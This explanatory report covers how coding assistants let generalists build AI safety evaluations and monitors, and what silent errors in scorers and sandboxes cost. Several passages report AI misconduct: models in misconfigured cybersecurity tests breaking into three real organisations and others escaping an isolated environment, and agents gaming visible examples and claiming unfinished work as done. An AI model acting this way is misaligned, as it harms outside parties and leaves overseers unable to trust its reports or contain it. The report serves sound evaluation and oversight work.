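# AI coding assistants and the building of AI safety tools: who can build them, and how good the code is

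## Coding assistants, safety tooling and the ways code can be wrong

An AI coding assistant is an AI system that helps a person write or change software. Some assistants only finish a line of code as the programmer types it. Others take an instruction in ordinary English and work on it for hours. Because they can give instructions in English, people with little or no training in programming can now get software that runs.

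Safety tooling is software that people use to test, monitor, interpret or restrain AI systems. The most common kind is the evaluation, a program that gives a model tasks and scores its answers or actions. Other kinds include monitors, which check what a model is doing while it works, and interpretability libraries, which researchers use to inspect the calculations inside a model. Building these tools used to take a decent programmer, but with coding assistants it may no longer. That matters more here than in most software, because a faulty evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe.

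### How a coding agent works

Early assistants completed lines or blocks that a developer had begun, according to *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026). The developer still decided what came next. A coding agent is an assistant that reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps on its own. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, contrasts the agent with inline assistants that see only the open file. The agent can search a whole project and change several files together.

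A language model by itself only produces text. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "coding harness" for the software around the model that helps it write and edit code. The harness gives the model a set of tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. When the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model sees next. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

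Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. (A test is a small program that checks whether another program behaves as expected.) The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the login file and the test file, edits the login code and runs the tests again. All three pass. The agent then reports that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends.

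No person decided that the job was done. The evidence of success was three passing tests, and the session would have looked the same if those tests had checked the wrong thing. The user can interrupt, require approval for each step or limit the number of turns, but none of that happens unless the user chooses it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work. Users corrected the agent, rejected its output or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and the agents rarely asked what the user meant.

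The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for building software by describing what is wanted and accepting the generated code with little or no reading of it. In the loosest definition that Siddeeq and colleagues give, the developer states what is wanted in natural language and the model writes and revises the code. Karpathy's stricter sense is the one that matters for code quality. Someone who has an agent write everything and then reads every line is not vibe coding in this sense.

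Baumann and colleagues count a session as vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer finally saved to the project. By that measure, 41% of sessions overall were vibe coding, and the share rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. But the measure doesn't show whether the developer read the code. In more than a third of those sessions, the user acted as what the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", correcting the output in detail. So the count probably overstates vibe coding in the strict sense, at least among these early adopters.

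Agents' ability to work unaided has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a human expert and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, a common measure described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In METR's November 2026 update, the leading models handle tasks of about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, double the share in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

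### A small evaluation, taken apart

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with Meridian Labs to develop *Inspect*, a free framework for writing evaluations. One of its introductory examples is a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the contestant has to find a secret string, the flag, on a computer system. The example takes about twenty lines of code, which specify a file of tasks, the tools the model may use, a sandbox for it to work in and a scorer.

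The UK AI Security Institute recommends that newcomers give a language model the documentation, and publishes a version of the whole manual for that purpose. A person with a coding agent and no programming background could plausibly have the example running the same day. But it might not measure anything, because there could be a mistake in any of its parts.

Each task pairs an input with a target, the answer that counts as right. If the author copies a flag wrongly into the task file, every model that finds the real flag fails. Multiple-choice questions allow a subtler error. In another of the institute's examples, the dataset stores the correct option as a number counted from zero, and one line of code turns the number into a letter. If an author or an agent reuses that line on a dataset that counts from one, the answer key shifts forward by one letter, and right answers count as wrong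 unless an out-of-range letter happens to stop the program.

The tools a model is given, and the rules for using them, determine what an evaluation tests. The capture-the-flag example gives the model a tool for running commands and three attempts at submitting the flag. Allowing three attempts instead of one makes the test easier, but a newcomer may never look at the single digit that sets the limit. Other limits are harder to see. When a command produces more than ten megabytes of output, the built-in sandboxes keep only the end of it and still report success, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* page. If the relevant line was near the top, it is lost.

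A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the model's commands run, so that they cannot damage the evaluator's computer or reach other people's. Inspect's automatic settings for the usual kind of sandbox block network access. But if an author supplies a settings file, it replaces all the automatic settings, including the line that blocks the network. The underlying software then allows outbound internet access by default, and the evaluation runs as before. Inspect also has an option called "local", which runs commands without a sandbox despite its safe-sounding name.

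Experts have this problem too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests in which the company's models had internet access although they had been told otherwise. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the specialist firm that built the tests noticed the misconfiguration until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, which the first search had missed. It also revised its view that these were mainly operational failures, because the models had disregarded good evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four.

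Defaults can take some of this burden off the author. Sandboxes on METR's evaluation platform have no internet access unless someone asks for it, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*.

The last part is the scorer, which determines whether an attempt counts as a success. The example uses a ready-made scorer called "includes", whose source code is on the UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* page. It converts the model's answer and the target to lower case and checks whether the target appears anywhere in the answer. This works well for a flag, because nobody writes a long string of odd characters by accident, but it works badly for short answers. One of the institute's own teaching examples uses this scorer with the target "Yes" for a question about whether a certain file exists, so a model that replies "I can't say yes or no" passes.

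That is a false pass, meaning a failed attempt scored as a success. Switching to a stricter scorer can produce false fails, in which correct answers are marked wrong. The "match" scorer, for example, expects the target at the end of the answer by default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* page. A model asked for the capital of France would therefore get no credit for "Paris is the capital of France". A third approach is to have a language model do the grading. This suits free-form answers, but the model under test grades its own answers unless the author names a different grader. The right scorer depends on what the answers look like, which the author can learn by reading some of them.

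### Crashes, silent errors and vulnerabilities

Software faults, including the mistakes above, differ in how they come to light. A crash is easy to notice because the program stops, usually with a message. The harness passes that message back to the coding agent, which can try a repair. Beginners without an assistant get stuck on crashes, so no longer seeing them feels like competence, but only the most obvious faults have been removed.

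A silent error is a fault that lets the program run but gives a plausible, wrong result. The shifted answer key and the over-generous scorer are both examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* shows how such errors differ from crashes. If a scorer crashes, Inspect records an error and, by default, halts the run, but if the scorer runs normally and returns the wrong verdict, that verdict goes into the results with all the others. To notice the error, someone must already have an idea of what the result should be or read the model's answers one by one, and often nobody does.

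A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. The program still does everything its owner wants, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the fault. A security specialist, a scanning program or an attacker may find it. Baumann and colleagues ran such a scanner over the code in their collection. Code from sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything got about 3.8 times as many warnings per line as code that people wrote themselves, though these warnings are not known break-ins.

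How much each fault matters depends on what the software is for, and in software that measures something, the silent error is the worst of the three. Users of an ordinary application usually know roughly what the right output is, so a customer billed ten times the price will complain. But people run an evaluation because they do not know the answer. If a model scores 12% on a set of hacking challenges when the true figure is 60%, there is no second source to reveal the mistake, and the 12% goes into a safety report or a decision about release. The direction of the error also matters, because false fails in a test of dangerous abilities and false passes in a test of good behaviour both make a model look harmless.

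A vulnerability does harm only if an attacker can reach it. A public website that holds customer records is constantly exposed to strangers, while a question-and-answer evaluation on a researcher's own machine mostly isn't. Findings about insecure web applications therefore may not fully apply to safety tooling.

The one large exception is the model under test. According to Anthropic's incident report, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic's own models had instead found an open path. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a capable model may gain full control of the container it runs in, and METR explains how to put a scorer or hidden tests where the model cannot reach them over the network. Sandboxes and any other safety tooling that an AI agent can act on need the same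 scrutiny as public-facing software.

### Three kinds of builder

Non-experts include at least three kinds of people, who are likely to miss different faults in the code they build. Discussions of who can now build AI safety tools tend to treat them as one group.

Someone who cannot code can describe the evaluation and look at its output, but can't read the code itself. They may still have domain expertise, meaning an understanding of the problem the software is meant to solve. A biologist who writes a test of biological knowledge, for example, can recognize a wrong answer. A software engineer new to AI safety is in nearly the reverse position. The engineer will probably think about what the sandbox can connect to, but may then pick a scorer that runs without errors and measures the wrong thing. A safety researcher who codes poorly might doubt the 12% figure but be unable to find the line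 of code responsible for it.

"Non-expert" is accurate only for someone without training or experience in programming. "Generalist" better describes anyone who builds safety tooling but lacks specialist expertise in AI safety research, software, or both.

An assistant fills some of these gaps better than others. METR recently had models design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models write code very well. This contrast suggests that the safety researcher gains more from an assistant than the engineer does, though METR tested models alone, not people working with them.

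There are three separate questions: who can build working software with an assistant, what goes wrong in that software, and how anyone can detect the faults, particularly when the builder cannot read the code and the program seems to work. Most of the evidence on all three comes from ordinary software. The main exception is Inspect Evals, a safety library built by outside contributors.

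## Two trials of people working beyond their skills

Two randomised trials have tested whether an AI assistant lets people do technical work they never learned to do. In one, management consultants did data science, and in the other, software engineers wrote code with a library that was new to them. Both used chat assistants that are now old, and both ended with a quiz that participants took without the assistant.

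### Consultants doing data science

The first trial ran at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in March and April 2024. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report that they randomly assigned 986 consultants to two groups, and that 487 of the consultants finished. One group got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and short training in using it for technical problems. The control group got similar training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. To set a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

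Each consultant did two tasks, drawn at random from three, with 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to write Python that cleaned and merged two sales datasets and picked out the top five customers. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

In the statistics task, participants had to interpret plots, work out probabilities, and find the mistakes in a ChatGPT-style plan for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. In the prediction task, they built a model from past football results and estimated how predictable each match was. The researchers designed all three tasks so that anyone who simply let ChatGPT answer would get them wrong.

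| Task | Shortfall from data scientists, without ChatGPT | Shortfall with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points | 14 points | 49 points |
| Statistics | 32 points | 12 points | 20 points |
| Prediction | 43 points | 26 points | 18 points (17 in the detailed results) |

On the coding task, consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' benchmark with ChatGPT and 29% without it, according to *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024). Across all consultants with ChatGPT, the gap to the data scientists was 14 points, which could be due to chance, though only about 30 data scientists did that task. The data scientists were clearly ahead on the other two tasks. They worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show how far ahead they would have been with ChatGPT.

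The coding score also overstates how well the consultants did. Wiles and colleagues had planned to count how many people found the right five customers, but only five of the 167 people who submitted the task with ChatGPT did, and nobody without it did. The researchers blamed the time limit and instead scored how many of the ten necessary steps each person got right. That is a fair measure of progress, but a program with nine of the ten steps correct can still give the wrong answer, and an evaluation needs the right one.

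The consultants' existing knowledge probably explains some of their success. They often clean data with spreadsheets and other tools that need no code, so they could recognise correct output even when they couldn't read the Python that produced it. Sack and colleagues call this knowledge critical. The consultants had less relevant knowledge for the prediction task. ChatGPT tended to misinterpret the goal when someone pasted in the whole task, and some participants followed its mistaken approach. On that task, even people who could already code were 20 points behind the data scientists, although they came within five points on the other two.

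Afterwards, everyone answered five questions on coding, statistics and machine learning without ChatGPT. The group that had used ChatGPT did no better than the control group, and people who had just done the coding task did no better than people who hadn't. This is weak evidence about learning, since the quiz was short and unannounced. It also doesn't show that using ChatGPT harmed learning, because the control group learned no more.

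The ChatGPT users came away with a less accurate idea of what the tool could do. The researchers described four problems that GPT-4 could not solve and asked participants how likely it was to solve each one. Those who had used ChatGPT gave estimates five to ten percentage points higher than those who hadn't.

### Engineers learning a new library

People who already program have a better chance of learning something in an hour. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 engineers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. Anthropic, where the research took place, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

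The engineers had 35 minutes to write two pieces of code: a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and said a quiz would follow.

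People with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

AI may still speed up beginners, even though the main trial found no clear speed-up. In a pilot with 20 people, the group with AI was significantly faster because people without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin therefore gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial. This made it a cleaner test of learning Trio, but it also removed one of the problems an assistant is best at solving.

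The quiz had 14 questions on concepts, reading code and debugging. The group with AI scored about 50% and the group without it 67% (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code, though the researchers had not planned that breakdown.

Their explanation is that people learned from their mistakes. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical engineer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as passing it the wrong kind of object, and fixing them required learning something that the quiz later tested. When an assistant writes correct code the first time, its user doesn't run into these errors or learn from them. The trial didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the debugging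 result.

Results also varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
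| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. This doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups are tiny, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the trial randomised access to the assistant but not how people used it. Curious or capable engineers may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes.

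The bottom row has the same problem, since the people who kept asking for help may have been the ones struggling. The result is still a bad sign for anyone who plans to make up for missing skill by asking the assistant whether the code is right.

### Producing code and judging it

Both trials separate the ability to produce code that does roughly what its author wanted from the ability to judge whether the code is right and, if it isn't, why. Programmers used to learn much of how to judge code while struggling to write it. An assistant removes that struggle, so people can produce code long before they can judge it, and perhaps without ever learning to.

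This reading goes somewhat beyond what the trials measured, since neither tested whether people could find faults in the program they had just written. Trio's debugging questions come closest, but they tested knowledge of a library. The Trio result is also stronger, because its engineers learned less with AI than without it, while BCG's consultants learned no more with it.

BCG's statistics task, however, asked people to correct a faulty analysis, and those with ChatGPT scored 20 points higher. So an assistant can also help with judging, at least while it is available, and in most jobs it stays available. The loss of unaided skill matters mainly when the assistant's judgement fails, because its user has nothing else to fall back on.

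### Experiments since then

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up, *(Im)Paired Programming*, this time with a coding agent. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used the agent, which edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

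The agent users finished faster and their games met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then added features to their game without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better at this, even though they started from better code. Among the agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of their own code, so the quality of the finished game no longer indicated how skilled its developer was.

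Reviewing the agent's edits carefully seemed to help comprehension. Students who approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, against 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next prompt. But the careful reviewers had also started with stronger skills, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Encouragingly, the agent users rated their own understanding lower, and across the trial such ratings correlated with actual scores. People can apparently tell when they don't understand their code, though most still preferred the agent.

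The gap can also last beyond the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 59 students three introductory exercises in the programming language C and analysed the results of 55. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises, and those with only web search scored 69%. When asked questions about the exercises immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group scored 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

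Other research doesn't support a general claim that AI harms learning. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming education. When students could use AI in the final assessment, the AI groups did much better (0.76 standard deviations). When they couldn't, the difference was close to zero (−0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). This looks more like the BCG result than the Trio one, because students performed better with the tool and, on average, learned about as much as they would have without it.

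*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a large trial, found a benefit. In it, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later. The topics included gene editing and carbon capture, so the result may not carry over to code, but the students' goal probably matters more than the subject. They knew their task was to learn, and most of the AI users asked for explanations. The few who had AI write for them lost their advantage within the week.

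Shen and Tamkin's engineers, by contrast, were told to hurry. Someone who needs a working evaluation by Friday is under similar pressure and is likely to use the assistant in the way that teaches them least.

Assistants can also push people towards learning. In a trial with 54 learners, *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two that did not give complete solutions. Learners gained most from one of these two, which had them run and debug code themselves. But few people who just want a finished tool would choose such an assistant.

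None of these experiments followed people for months, so they are weak evidence about long-term skill. They also didn't test the strongest agents of late 2026, which can do far more than GPT-4o. If an agent's code were nearly always right, its user would have less need to judge it. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), programs from a careful agent workflow failed less often than standard human-written versions, which gives some support to this hope. But those failures were faults that people tend to notice, such as memory errors and infinite loops, not silent errors.

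Research on agents' own judgement is less reassuring. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes coding agents that tailored their work to the examples they could see and reported finishing things that their own logs showed they hadn't. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents asked to review code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code. So current agents probably haven't closed the gap between producing code and judging it, and may have widened that gap by making code so easy to produce.

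Students who work with such agents report the same gap in their own skills. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students near the end of their degrees, most of whom had already worked in software development. Of those surveyed, 61% thought they could instruct an agent well enough to get the result they wanted, but only 36% thought they could assess whether its code was correct. More than half doubted that they could debug an error without help.

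### Writing an evaluation

A generalist who writes an evaluation with an assistant will probably get a program running quickly, much as the BCG consultants did. They then need to be able to recognise a wrong result, as the consultants could when they looked at a cleaned sales table.

People building an evaluation mostly can't check its final score, since nobody knows the correct score in advance. In this respect an evaluation resembles BCG's prediction task, which had no single right answer. The consultants stayed furthest behind the specialists on that task.

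Single answers are easier to check. A biologist testing a model's knowledge of biology can grade each reply and compare that grade with the scorer's, without reading any Python. This won't catch every fault, but it lets builders who can't judge the scorer as a whole check it one answer at a time.

How much an AI assistant helps depends on how far the builder is from the subject. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI lets people in one occupation do the work of another. Marketing specialists and technical staff at IG, a British financial technology firm, tried to write web articles to the standard of the analysts who normally write them. With AI, the marketers nearly matched the analysts at developing ideas, according to Business Report's *The 'AI wall' is real, and it's limiting what workers can do*. Expertise still mattered in the writing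 itself, where the people furthest from the field gained little. By analogy, a safety researcher who codes poorly should get more out of an assistant than someone who knows neither safety research nor software, though nobody has tested this.

According to *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), less experienced vibe coders may notice a problem but be unable to fix it. They can describe it to the assistant and ask for a repair, but then they need a way to check the repair.

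*Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation for which researchers did much of the programming with AI tools. To check that it presented questions and scored answers correctly, they wrote test cases by hand and inspected the data with visualisation tools. One of them also reviewed all the AI output before they released the code. A builder who can't read code could do much of the first two checks but would need someone else for the review.

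## Who succeeds with a coding agent in 400,000 recorded sessions

Most of these experiments, like the trial at BCG, gave people a set task and a time limit. Usage records instead cover people who chose their own projects and worked on them with a full coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026.

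Anthropic concludes that success depends much more on how well people understand the problem than on whether they have a coding background. If that holds for safety tooling, a safety researcher who can barely program could build good evaluations. But the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 400,000 sessions, because a language model produced most of the data.

### How a model rated users and results

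The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, to answer fixed questions about each session's transcript, and they saw only the totals. The study covers interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns, and leaves out automated use.

The model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, not their general ability, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user framed instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or be corrected by it. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust therefore counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it gets a case wrong.

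The model inferred occupation from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts still counts as a lawyer. It could assign an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

Success was harder to measure because the researchers couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted. The model classified each session as a success, a partial success or a failure. For "verified success", it also had to find at least one piece of concrete evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, or a commit (a saved change to a project) or pull request (a proposed change to a shared code repository) that matched the work. The user saying the job was done could also count.

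Code from a "verified" session may therefore still be incorrect or insecure. Passing tests may check the wrong thing, and the agent may have written them. A commit shows only that someone saved the code. Anthropic also says it can't tell whether anyone went on to use the code.

### What the sessions show

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took about ten actions per instruction.

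Occupation made little difference to success. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software workers. This may be because they are good at delegating, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

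Rated expertise made a bigger difference.

| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

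A session counted as hitting trouble if it contained clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if it then failed without producing any code. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated software workers from everyone else.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only a little better than intermediates. The agent also took about 12 actions per instruction from experts, compared with 5 from novices. Much of that difference seems to come from the kinds of tasks experts take on, since after similar adjustments each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions per instruction.

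### Does domain expertise matter more than coding?

The main problem is that the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. Asking the agent to verify its work is a sign of expertise, and the resulting passing tests are a sign of success. A user who types "run the tests before you finish" can score higher on both even if the code is no better. A smooth session may also make its user look competent.

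This overlap probably explains part of the gap in verified success. It matters less for partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, and novices did worse on that measure too. But the same model still made both judgements.

Nobody has a good way to check those judgements at this scale. Anthropic found that its model's labels broadly matched the automatic records of each session and usually matched a stronger model's labels. The automatic records can confirm that code changed, but not that a user was an expert. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer.

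METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has a similar problem. In 34 samples, a model's estimates of how long tasks would take people were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR didn't separately check how well the model could tell which parts of the work had succeeded.

"Domain expertise" in Anthropic's study includes programming skill. The rating measures skill at the task, and in 56% of sessions the task was writing, fixing or testing code, or coordinating other agents that did this work. Anthropic's example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of a codebase. Many of the "domain experts" may be good programmers, so their higher success rate can't show that domain knowledge matters more than coding skill.

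The remaining comparison is between occupations, but occupation is a poor measure of coding skill. Many scientists and financial analysts program regularly, and a lawyer using Claude Code in early 2026 was probably not typical. Users also chose their own tasks, so if engineers brought harder problems, similar success rates would hide a difference in ability.

Familiarity with Claude could also explain some of the results. Long-term users succeed more often, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*, and Anthropic didn't adjust its expertise comparison for how long someone had used Claude.

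Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if people outside software believe they can use it, but it published many of these limitations itself. It also let METR analyse about 250,000 other Claude Code conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). METR was still working on that analysis in August. Its study is about time saved, so it will be at most a partial check on the claims about expertise.

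The novices' disadvantage is probably real, since it appears on every measure. The small gap between occupations shows that many people outside software can get code they are willing to accept. But the study doesn't separate understanding the problem from knowing how to program.

### Students who couldn't see the code

A smaller experiment measured programming knowledge directly. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 university students in Zurich build small web applications with an agent. The students never saw any code and could only describe what they wanted, try the result and ask for changes.

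Everyone did the same three tasks. They recreated a sample application, added features to another, and worked on a toy application whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. One of the researchers graded the results feature by feature without knowing whose they were. The students also took short tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept.

Students who knew more computer science built better applications (correlation 0.39), as did students who wrote better (0.29). After the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the link with computer science was still clear (0.28), but the link with writing could have been due to chance (0.19, p = 0.066). Together, computer science knowledge and writing skill explained about a fifth of the variation in scores.

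Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science helps even people who can't see the code because it teaches them to break a problem into parts and specify how a program should behave. An expert rated the students' prompts without seeing their other results, and these ratings correlated with the quality of the applications the students went on to build (0.48). This fits Anthropic's finding, since precise instructions were one of the signs its model used to identify experts.

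The results conflict on how much a coding background helps. The student experiment is better designed to answer this question because it tested knowledge directly, gave everyone the same tasks and had a person grade the finished applications. But it is far smaller, with 100 students compared with about 235,000 Claude Code users, and it can't establish causation. Every student had taken an introductory computer science course, so it provides little evidence about complete beginners.

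The experiment also didn't test domain expertise. One task was to build a meal planner that stayed within cost and nutrition limits, which takes no special knowledge. The results show that computer science knowledge probably helps, but not whether it helps more than understanding the problem.

Better agents may have reduced the advantage. Thorgeirsson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. In the web-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, novices who used a coding agent wrote code as accurate as the experts'.

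The students who most often used language models did worse (−0.26). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and weaker writers may use AI more. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that people succeed because they have practiced with AI tools.

### Who checks the code

People may differ more in how they check an agent's work than in how they get it to build something. *From Prompting to Verification* surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The researchers recruited them in early 2026 through Prolific, a website for research participants. Most used ChatGPT, and relatively few used a dedicated coding agent.

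The three groups tended to agree that AI-written code can be well structured but is often flawed and can look right while behaving wrongly. They differed more in how they dealt with these flaws.

About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only people who said they never checked it were non-developers. When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging the code themselves. They were also more likely to say they gave up because they couldn't understand the code. Their median agreement with that statement was 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3 for novices and 2 for professionals.

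People in all three groups usually ran the code once to see whether it worked, and professionals were not clearly less willing than the others to trust code they didn't fully understand. Running a program once catches crashes but few silent errors, so professional experience doesn't guarantee good checking.

People who did more coding without AI checked AI-written code more often and were less likely to just ask the AI again. Once the analysis included this and other usage habits, whether someone was a non-developer, novice or professional no longer clearly predicted their behaviour. With only 162 people, the survey could easily have missed a small difference between the groups.

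These are also people's own accounts of what they do. Someone who can't read code may say they "check" it when they mean they click through the program. The group labels are uncertain too, because 25 of 96 people who described their experience twice, about four weeks apart, gave a different answer the second time.

The survey and Anthropic both found that people with less experience give up more often. The survey also suggests why people outside software can have similar success rates in Anthropic's data and still end up with worse code. If a user accepts a program without checking it and saves it to their project, the session can count as a verified success.

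After accounting for the better code that agent users started with, Balepur and colleagues found that students who had used an agent did worse at extending their code unaided than students who had used a chatbot.

### Domain expertise in safety tooling

For an evaluation, "the domain" includes more than AI safety. Someone has to know the subject of the test, such as biology or hacking, and someone has to know how to measure a model's behaviour, including what would count as evidence of it and what else could produce the same score. For a hacking evaluation, a security engineer may know more that is relevant than a safety researcher who works on theory. For an evaluation of whether a model deceives its users, general engineering experience is little help in deciding what counts as deception.

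Anthropic's work with outside researchers shows why measurement is a separate skill. Three research groups, including METR, wrote questions for Claude to answer about large collections of conversations. This is much like an evaluation in which one model grades another.

The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions worked well there but gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which Anthropic says are less casual. The researchers couldn't read the Claude conversations, so these errors were hard to catch.

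Some errors came from the questions. When asked to criticise a conversation, Claude will find something to criticise even if the model in it behaved well, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic removed all the results for one question from the Oxford group's study because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It recommends giving Claude a way to answer "nothing notable", or first selecting the conversations in which something relevant happened.

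Someone could easily make the same mistake when building a monitor with a coding agent. Suppose the monitor prompts a model with "What did the agent do wrong in this session?" The code would run and its tests could pass, but the monitor would report wrongdoing in almost every session. One extra sentence of English might fix this, but the builder would need to understand why the question is bad, and knowing more Python wouldn't help with that.

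A software engineer who is new to safety is at risk of this kind of mistake. The engineer can probably get the program working and write tests for the scorer, but those tests will only check that it does what the engineer intended, so they will pass even if the engineer has misunderstood what the evaluation should measure. A safety researcher could help by writing down examples of answers that should pass and fail before the engineer builds the scorer. The researcher could then grade some of the model's real answers without seeing the scores.

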